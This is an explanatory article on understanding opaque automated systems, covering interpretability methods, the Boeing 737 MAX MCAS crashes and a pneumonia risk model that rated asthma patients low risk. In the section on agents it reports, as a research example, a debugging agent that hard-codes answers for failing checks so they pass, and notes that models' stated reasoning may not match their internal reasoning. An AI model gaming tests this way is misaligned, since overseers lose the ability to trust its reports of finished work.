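# Understanding how opaque automated systems work when they do high-stakes jobs

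## What it means to understand an automated worker, and who would need to

An automated system turns inputs into outputs or actions through internal steps, called its mechanism. The system is opaque to anyone who does not know those steps. Many systems that now do high-stakes work are opaque to the people around them, including software that moves the control surfaces of an aircraft, models that estimate a patient's risk of dying, self-driving cars, and language models that write and repair code. Research on understanding such systems is called interpretability, explainability or transparency, and draws on computer science, safety engineering, philosophy and law.

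The problem usually arises when an organization such as a hospital, an airline or a software firm has a job to fill, and a developer offers a system that does the job well in tests. Nobody at the organization can explain how the system reaches its results, and often nobody at the developer can either. A hospital, for example, must decide whether good test results are enough to justify using the system, and if a patient is later harmed, somebody must find out why.

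### What there is to understand

A hospital that claims to understand its risk model may mean that it knows the model's behaviour: how often the model is right, for which patients, and where it stops being reliable. It may also mean that it knows the mechanism by which the model produces its predictions or, after a patient dies, why the model was wrong about that patient.

Knowing how something works is different from knowing whether it works, and people often know only one of the two. Shen (2022) points out in *Trust in AI* that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Gamblers also back chess players whose thinking they could not follow. Conversely, a programmer can read every line of a long program and still have to run it to find out whether it works.

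Explaining a failure can also require knowledge of the particular run in which it happened. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel distinguishes this from knowledge of the algorithm and knowledge of how the code carries it out. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. An engineer who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could still fail to explain a bad reading, because the explanation lies in the record of that run on that hardware and data. Creel also argues that speed alone doesn't make computers opaque. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast for a person to follow, but an engineer can examine it afterwards if someone has kept the code and the logs.

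### Who would need to understand it

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that the useful question about a system is who it is interpretable to. The paper distinguishes six roles, including the people whose data trained the system and the people its decisions affect. Four parties matter most to the decision to trust a system with work.

A developer builds the system and has the most obvious use for knowing how it works, which is to improve it. An operator uses and supervises the system, and needs to know its limits and when to overrule it. Operators need to understand its internals mainly where that helps them give it the right inputs. An auditor examines the system for someone else, either by testing it before use or by reconstructing what it did. A regulator decides on behalf of the public whether the system may be used at all, and usually relies on evidence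 that others have gathered.

These parties do not always want the same things. In Tomsett and colleagues' example of a loan application, the applicant wants to know what would lower the risk score, and the lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the score. The applicant has no say in whether the lender uses the model, but has an interest in being able to challenge the result.

Regulators also differ in when they get involved. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration generally takes part early in the development of a safety system, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration more often comes in near the end. The report calls for manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to study safety after accidents.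 It also calls for an independent body to analyse the causes of incidents, and for rules that force upgrades to remove those causes. A developer might meet the first demand through behavioural testing alone, but the others presuppose that somebody can find out why a failure happened.

### Opacity by secrecy and opacity by learning

*How the machine thinks*, an article on classification and ranking systems, distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, when a company or a state has not disclosed how a system works; technical illiteracy; and machine learning itself, along with the scale at which it runs. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or a clear manual partly remedies illiteracy. Neither helps much with a learned network, because even its designers do not know the rule it follows.

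Developers choose the data, the form of the network and the procedure that adjusts its numerical weights until its errors shrink. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Creel similarly distinguishes two algorithms in every machine learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. A developer can publish the first in full without knowing the second. Developers can also see the weights. With the weights and an input image, an engineer could in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron through to the final answer, but the trace would not show why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

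So "nobody told the operator" and "nobody knows" are different complaints, and they call for different remedies. An operator may well have both.

### Two models with the same score

It matters which rule a system uses, even when its answers are right, because the rule can fail when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. The researchers trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

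A model that used shape would have got the same score on the original test, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No score can distinguish these rules as long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

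D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training searches a large family of possible models for one with a low average error on data like the training data. If many models in the family reach almost the same low error, training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and measuring that error alone cannot show whether it is a good one. Similarly, when a system of equations has more unknowns than equations, many solutions fit equally well.

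D'Amour and colleagues took production-grade training procedures for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed from which training starts. The resulting models did equally well on data held back from training, but in every application they diverged on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. Two medical models with the same design, training data and measured accuracy may therefore behave differently when used in a hospital.

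The star-and-moon network also shows what the main methods of investigation can do. Behavioural testing judges a system by what it does on chosen inputs, so it needs only black-box access, the ability to query the model. A tester could move one star to another corner, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. This counterfactual test would expose the network's fault at once, but only if somebody thought to move the star.

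The tester would not have needed that act of imagination with an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its actual decision rule. A developer who read "top right or bottom left means star" would immediately see that the rule was flawed.

A post hoc explanation keeps the opaque model and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. One widely used method, LIME, runs the model on variations of a single case and fits a simpler, linear model to the outputs. For the star, it may or may not highlight the corner of the picture. Barez and colleagues report that different post hoc methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters.

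Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal representations and computations. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that intervenes on a model's internals to establish what causes what. A researcher would look for internal activity that tracks position, change it, and check whether "star" turns into "moon". This requires being able to inspect and alter the internals, called white-box access, which outsiders often lack.

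### When the system is a worker

*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) uses the term "static" for systems that map an input to an output in a single step, such as image classifiers, spam filters and credit-risk models. These systems typically keep no memory of earlier cases. A person reads the output and decides what to do, so the system serves as an adviser.

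An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and responding to the results. Cherep and colleagues classify agents as behavioural systems. Each action an agent takes changes the situation it faces next, and its designers cannot fully predict its behaviour from its design.

The paper's example is a pair of debugging agents, each asked to fix a faulty program so that it passes a set of automatic checks. Agent A writes in special answers for the cases that were failing, while Agent B works out the broader class of error and repairs the structure of the program. Both pass every check. In the paper's notation, a metric M "does not identify" a property φ that people care about, such as robustness, when two agents have the same value of M but differ in φ. The star and moon example shows the same problem, but here the evidence also includes a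 trail of actions, so an examiner could tell A from B by looking at the size and generality of each edit.

Examiners can also vary an agent's surroundings. Cherep and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers intercepted an online shop's web pages and altered prices, ratings and other cues before an agent saw them. The agents were far more sensitive to every cue than human shoppers were.

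For an operator, the largest change is losing the chance to check a system's output before it takes effect. A doctor who reads a risk score can set it aside, but an agent may have edited the files or placed the order before anyone reads its reasons. The National Academies draw a similar distinction in older technology. Medical imaging software advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, whereas the usual approach to safety-critical systems is to assure compliance without human intervention and to demonstrate it before deployment. An agent that works unattended is closer to the stricter category.

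An automated worker's stated reasons may not help much even when someone reads them. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer or act, which gives investigators a record that image classifiers don't leave. But Cherep and colleagues cite evidence that language models' plausible explanations of their outputs may not reflect their internal reasoning. Examining a model's internals is also harder for long jobs, which involve many tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a model's internal circuits account for the production of only a single token.

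### Must anyone know the mechanism?

One school of thought holds that people should understand how a system works before they give it high-stakes work. This view predates the current generation of AI. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey of opinion by the AI research institute MIRI, quotes the engineer Nusser, who observed in 2009 that specialists in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will do well on every possible input.

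In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) strengthened the argument and extended it to oppose post hoc explanation. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice, and that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes Rudin's proposed rule that deployers should not use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This rule would probably keep black boxes out of such decisions almost entirely.

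The case for understanding the most capable systems is different, because nobody has a readable substitute for them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how systems so central to the economy and to security work, and he hopes research will make their internals legible in time. Barez and colleagues argue more specifically that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but cannot show that it lacks one or guarantee how it will behave on inputs unlike those tested. In the same survey, they acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and do not automatically bring control, and that the assumption that understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

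Shen argues the opposite, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen defines trusting a system as expecting it to meet a stated contract, such as a level of accuracy or fairness on a given population. The system's trustworthiness is the probability that it will do so, given the evidence about its behaviour. Anyone who can run the system at will can gather such evidence on any task and any data, so access to the internals is not strictly necessary. Such access is seldom sufficient either. Regulators do not license drugs on theory alone, and programmers test code they have already read. (The philosopher Alex John London has defended accuracy over explanation in medicine on related grounds.) Shen adds that transparency can mislead, citing experiments in which people were less able to correct a model's mistakes when they could see its internals.

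Shen concedes that gathering the evidence can take enormous effort, and that looking inside the system can save some of that effort, especially in finding faults. If an analysis shows that an image model recognises chocolate sauce by the presence of a spoon, its users know where it will fail before they have collected any failures.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest when the model is simple, its contract is clear, and there is plenty of data from the place of use. They disagree when nobody can write the contract down in full, or when the system will be used in conditions that no tester has sampled. Shen's argument also treats an AI system as a deterministic function without memory, which always gives the same output for the same input, but acknowledges that a system drifts from this ideal as its inputs escape human control. An agent working on a live network receives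 inputs that depend on its own earlier actions and on other people's responses, so a tester can rerun the model but can't recreate the events it responded to. Rudin's rule is also hard to apply to such agents. No interpretable model of similar skill is in sight for repairing a large program, so a deployer who could prove this could use the black box under the rule's own exception.

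## Boeing's MCAS: an automatic function that pilots were not told about

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was conventional software with no learned components, and Boeing's engineers knew the rule it followed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the pilots who flew with it did not know it existed. Between October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

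### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during design that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. US rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as an aircraft nears a stall, so Boeing altered the aerodynamics and added MCAS to push the nose back down. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, says in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash that Boeing also added MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch to it.

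A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack. MCAS ran on one of two flight control computers, alternating with each flight, and used only the vane on that computer's side. It became active when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the vane's reading passed a threshold that depended on speed. The computer then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. When the reading fell, the computer moved the stabiliser back.

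Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But using the switches also reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again if the vane still gave a high reading five seconds later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches each time to bring the aircraft fully back into trim, with the stabiliser set so that the column needed no force to hold it. With a faulty vane the cycle could go on indefinitely, and whenever a pilot undid only part of a movement, the next one added to what remained.

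On other 737s, a safeguard stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down when the pilot pulls back on the column. MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active. The pilots' remaining defence was a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. After using them, a pilot has to trim the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

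### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Boeing classified an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT explains that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous analyses that trace how single faults spread through a system, and the rules did not require MCAS to use a second sensor.

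The rating depended on how pilots would behave. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could overcome it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and carry out the emergency procedures they had memorised. It expected them to respond within three seconds.

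Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this testing in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and found that Boeing had simulated the movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the column to warn of a stall, and produces messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore dealt with the stabiliser movement without the other warnings that would accompany it in a real sensor fault.

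Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim each one out. KNKT's report is inconsistent on whether pilots ever tried the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator. Its factual chapter mentions a low-speed evaluation that Boeing rated "minor", but its analysis states that no such simulation took place.

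The assumptions failed on all three flights that had the fault. On the flight that crashed off Indonesia, the captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. KNKT points out that pulling was a natural response because he was reacting to a heavy column, not to MCAS. But the delay in using the trim switches was dangerous, because MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds and at that rate would reach its full limit in a little over nine.

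The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the system. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that a draft of the pilots' operating manual had described MCAS, but the description was removed during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the function. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing staff and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

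The panel also found gaps in Boeing's own knowledge of the finished aircraft. Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS changed, and never evaluated MCAS in those documents as a complete, integrated function. Its engineers knew the rule that MCAS followed, and readable code made it possible to analyze the rule's effects, but they had not worked out what would happen in a cockpit with a broken vane and a crew under stress.

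Boeing specified an "AOA DISAGREE" message as standard on every MAX. It should have appeared whenever the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. Because of an error in a supplier's software, it appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, after deliveries had begun, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

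### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Lion Air had not bought the optional angle-of-attack display, so no message showed that the left and right readings differed.

The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening as flight 043. The stick shaker started at take-off and ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain, who knew about the new vane, compared the instruments, found that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. After three nose-down movements, the captain decided that he had a runaway stabiliser,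 a fault for which pilots memorise a procedure, and used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor. When he later switched the motor back on, the movements returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

They had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They recovered without knowing that MCAS existed, and with a partly mistaken idea of what had gone wrong. In his report to the airline, the captain wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction", and he suspected that the difference in speed readings was the cause. MCAS is part of the speed trim system, so he was close, but he had not traced the problem to the vane.

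The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but left out the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches. KNKT attributes these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms related to the failure. An engineer in Jakarta followed the instructions for an altitude disagreement, flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft, which flew again the next morning. The instructions for the reported messages did not call for checking the vane's values. The missing "AOA DISAGREE" message would have led the engineer to instructions that did.

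The same aircraft took off as Lion Air 610 on 29 October with a new crew, who did not discuss the logged problems before departure. The stick shaker started again, along with the speed and altitude messages. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not perform them, and took minutes to find the written checklist. The checklist required a stable, trimmed aircraft, which MCAS prevented.

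For about six minutes the captain kept the aircraft under control by using the trim switches to counter MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer without ever having told him about these corrections. The first officer mostly pressed the switch for only a second or two at a time, while the stabiliser moved further nose-down. He ended up pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force, when the certification limit for a short two-handed effort was 75. Within a minute of the handover the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died.

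On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive. According to the NTSB, it described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down movements, and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Boeing had sent airlines a similar bulletin, and a few days later it sent them a description of MCAS.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off its left vane began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain undid only part of the movement. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them, which was the central step of the procedure. The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down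 position. The pilots had to keep pulling, and they reported that trimming by hand did not work. At high speed, air loads can make the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again. All 157 people on board died.

### Knowledge, procedure or warning

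Comparing the three flights rules out some simple explanations, but it cannot isolate a cause because there are only three and they differed in several ways. Flight 043 had an extra pilot and a captain who knew the vane had been replaced. The Ethiopian crew faced a much larger sensor error than the Lion Air crews did. The first officer of Lion Air 610 had a training record of difficulty with aircraft handling.

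Flight 043 shows that a crew can survive without knowing the mechanism if it recognises the right procedure in time. But knowing about the fault and carrying out the main step of the remedy may not be enough, as happened on Flight 302, because the order and timing of the steps also matter. The FAA's directive noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting out the motor, and a crew that did this fully would have had far less need of the hand wheel. Reading a directive is different from practising a procedure, however, and KNKT found that pilots moving from the older 737 to the MAX did not practise the runaway stabiliser procedure again during conversion training. MCAS also did not look much like the fault they had once practised. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and started again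 five seconds later.

Knowing something about how MCAS worked would still have given the crew of Lion Air 610 more options. MCAS worked only with the flaps up. Early in the flight, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, and then retracted them. A pilot who knew this would have had a reason to leave them down. KNKT also notes that a crew could have stopped using the electric trim switches, since each use reset MCAS and allowed another activation. Few pilots would think to do that without knowing how MCAS worked.

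An "AOA DISAGREE" message would have pointed the Jakarta engineer to the faulty part, but Boeing's procedure for it contained no action for the pilots, who already had a shaking control column and several other messages to deal with. The NTSB concluded that crews need systems that show them the most urgent action when many alerts arrive together. Two of its seven recommendations to the FAA were about setting standards for such diagnostic tools and installing them in airliners. Most of the others were about testing manufacturers' assumptions against everything that pilots would see and feel during a failure.

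None of the seven called for pilots to learn more about how automatic functions work. JATR came closer, recommending a documented process for deciding what goes into pilots' manuals. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, also urged designers to remove hazards through design where they can and rely less on pilots to deal with them.

Boeing's correction largely followed that principle. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both vanes agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot counteract it with the column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training, but with the redesigned MCAS, safety depends much less on pilots remembering them.

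The investigators disagreed over how much the Ethiopian crew's actions mattered. According to Flightradar24, Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named MCAS alone as the probable cause. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX* (2022) reports that the chief investigator, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS early. The American and French investigators both published separate comments, which is unusual. The NTSB (2022) did so because the Ethiopian report had omitted its comments, and the NTSB (2023) complained again that the report paid too little attention to human performance. The Americans accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures and that the airline had not prepared its pilots properly. The Ethiopians attributed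 the vane's failure to an electrical fault, while the Americans attributed it to an impact with an object, probably a bird.

Both accounts of the crew can be true. A well-drilled crew might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing had certified a design that needed such a crew.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails. Operators therefore have to handle rare and difficult cases without the everyday practice that would help.

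Bainbridge described several ways automation can leave operators less able to take over. Manual skill fades when people do not use it. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so those who only watch may never learn this. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks the current picture of the situation that an operator in continuous control builds up. The first officer of Lion Air 610 was in this position when he took over an aircraft that the captain had been holding level by constant trimming.

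People are poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. When a computer makes decisions faster, or from more information, than a person can, the operator checking them can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Written procedures do not fully solve the problem, because they cannot cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. The captain of flight 043 had to supply it when he chose the runaway stabiliser procedure from several that seemed to apply.

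The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training because its operators get the least practice. KNKT reports that in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the 737 had 25 stick-shaker activations during or shortly after take-off, most of them due to faulty angle-of-attack readings. That is about one for every ten million hours, so most pilots will never experience one outside a simulator, but a manufacturer with records from the whole fleet could see that more would occur.

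Bainbridge's argument does not fully fit MCAS, because MCAS did not take over a task that pilots used to perform and so cannot have eroded their skill at it. Instead, pilots had no chance to learn about the system. Telling them about it would have solved that problem, but not the shortage of practice.

### Aviation's rules for learned components

Boeing could have described MCAS accurately in the manual, but nobody can yet write an equally complete description of a neural network that picks out a runway in a camera image. Conventional aviation software standards call for tracing code back to written requirements, which is hard to do with a network's learned weights. The National Academies concluded that existing guidance is not enough for safety-critical systems and that machine learning needs new standards and testing methods.

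In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates operational explainability, which serves pilots and other users during a flight, from explainability for development and post-operations use, which serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. Pilots need relevant, suitably detailed information in time to act on it. EASA expects developers to time explanations according to how urgent the situation is. Engineers and investigators can take longer but need more information, including recorded data that helps them explain the system's behaviour after an event.

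The three MAX flights support this division. While the column was shaking, the pilots of Lion Air 610 needed to know that the left vane's reading was wrong, that the stabiliser was moving by itself and which switch would stop it. They had no use for the threshold values, which the investigators needed along with the reset rule and a second-by-second record. The flights also suggest that a two-way division could easily neglect the maintenance engineer, who has a few hours between flights to find the faulty part. With learned components, a short explanation on a cockpit display may come from a post hoc method, and a pilot would have no way to tell whether it matched the network's actual computation.

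EASA began to turn this guidance into rules in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which was open for comment until February 2026. It gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal binds manufacturers until the authorities adopt it.

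The FAA has moved more gradually than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and planned work, but contains no explanation requirements comparable to EASA's. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses, building on existing safety requirements and drawing on industry standards. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since the people who design and use it remain responsible. Its main technical distinction is between "learned" systems, which are trained and then left unchanged once in service, and "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA can examine a learned system once and approve that version, but it would have to keep checking a learning system.

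Even fixed systems receive updates. The National Academies note that most safety standards already require manufacturers to test and recertify a system when they change it, and that machine learning will require more of this. The MAX illustrates the difficulty. In 2016 Boeing's engineers deliberately raised one limit in MCAS about fourfold, and the safety documents did not reflect the change. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in many places at once, including some its developers did not mean to change.

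## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A model can learn a rule from data that predicts accurately but is dangerous to act on. The best-known medical example comes from the mid-1990s, when a team based mainly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The neural network was the most accurate, but the team decided not to use it on patients.

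### The data and the task

The project wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building a model for this, including logistic regression (a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors), a program that learned if-then rules, and a neural network. The data came from 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables that they knew or suspected to be linked to death, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood-test results. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

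Sending home a patient who then dies is a far worse mistake than admitting one who would have recovered anyway. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule-based decision support models*, pointed out that the model with the highest overall accuracy may not be the one that best avoids the worse mistake. Cooper and colleagues therefore counted how many patients had died among those each model predicted would survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients the models rated as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

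The neural network stood out more on another common measure, the AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, and scored 0.86 against 0.77 on a second pneumonia dataset. The network had only about 600 weights, which is tiny by modern standards, but Cooper and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to see what it had learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

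### The asthma rule

The rule-learning program was less accurate than the network, but anyone could read its output. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

Caruana, who worked on the project, wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that when the team asked its doctors about the rule, they thought it probably reflected a true pattern. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they would have admitted these patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The extra care worked so well that asthma patients died less often than others. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so the benefit of the care appeared in the models as an effect of asthma.

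This explanation was the doctors' inference. Caruana and colleagues also inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern, since the less accurate rule learner had found it. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but decided against using it because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

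### Why the test set could not expose the error

The researchers had drawn the test patients at random from the same records as the training patients, so both groups had received the same kind of care. Asthma patients in the test set also survived unusually often, so rating them low-risk improved a model's score. Correcting the rule would probably have made the score worse.

More data of the same kind would not have helped, and records from other hospitals would not have either if doctors there also treated asthma patients aggressively. The X-ray network that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens did badly at new hospitals, so its developers could see that something was wrong. The asthma pattern, however, could have held at every hospital until doctors acted on the model's low risk ratings and sent asthma patients home.

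Cooper and colleagues knew that records of hospital patients were a poor basis for decisions about home treatment. They stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The team could see from the readable rule that this assumption failed for asthma patients, even though it sounds reasonable in general.

The same prediction would have been correct for another purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to know that asthma patients usually survive with the treatment they normally get, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that treatment.

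### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. A model of this type gives each variable its own curve and adds up the values:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline score, and f₁ is the curve that turns the first variable, such as age, into a risk score. In logistic regression these curves must be straight lines, but here they can bend. The last kind of term covers pairs of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The training procedure first fits the single-variable curves, then ranks all pairs of variables by how much each improves the fit. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs.

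The resulting model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable modern methods. It again scored asthma as lowering risk, but this time anyone could see that score on a graph.

The table shows how an editor could remove it for one patient. The baseline and the age score come from Caruana and colleagues, and the other scores are invented for illustration. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the total score s into a probability p.

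| | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| All other findings | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total score | −3.67 | −3.37 | −3.07 |
| Probability of death | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

A hospital that treated patients at home when their risk was below 3% would send this patient home if it used the original model, but not if it used either edited version. Because the training procedure centres every curve to average zero over the training patients, deleting a curve leaves the average score unchanged.

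Removing the asthma term only stops the model from lowering the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The right score for asthma is presumably above zero, but doctors would have to choose the number because it can't be estimated from data that include no asthma patients treated at home.

Deleting the asthma term from the trained model is safer than dropping asthma from the data and training again. Caruana warns that dropping such variables does not solve the problem. A retrained model could pick up much of the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing. Keeping asthma in the data makes its effect visible, so people can edit it after training.

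The graphs also showed that the team had been right to fear unnoticed patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. Nobody had spotted these patterns in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that faster, more aggressive care was again the reason, but they called for further investigation before anyone edited those terms in the model.

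A readable curve can still be hard to interpret. The risk score jumps at about age 86, and the researchers couldn't tell whether doctors treated older patients differently or the jump was an artefact of the model. A model with many terms can also be hard to check in full. The same paper's model of hospital readmission has more than 4,000, though a doctor could check the handful that matter most for one patient.

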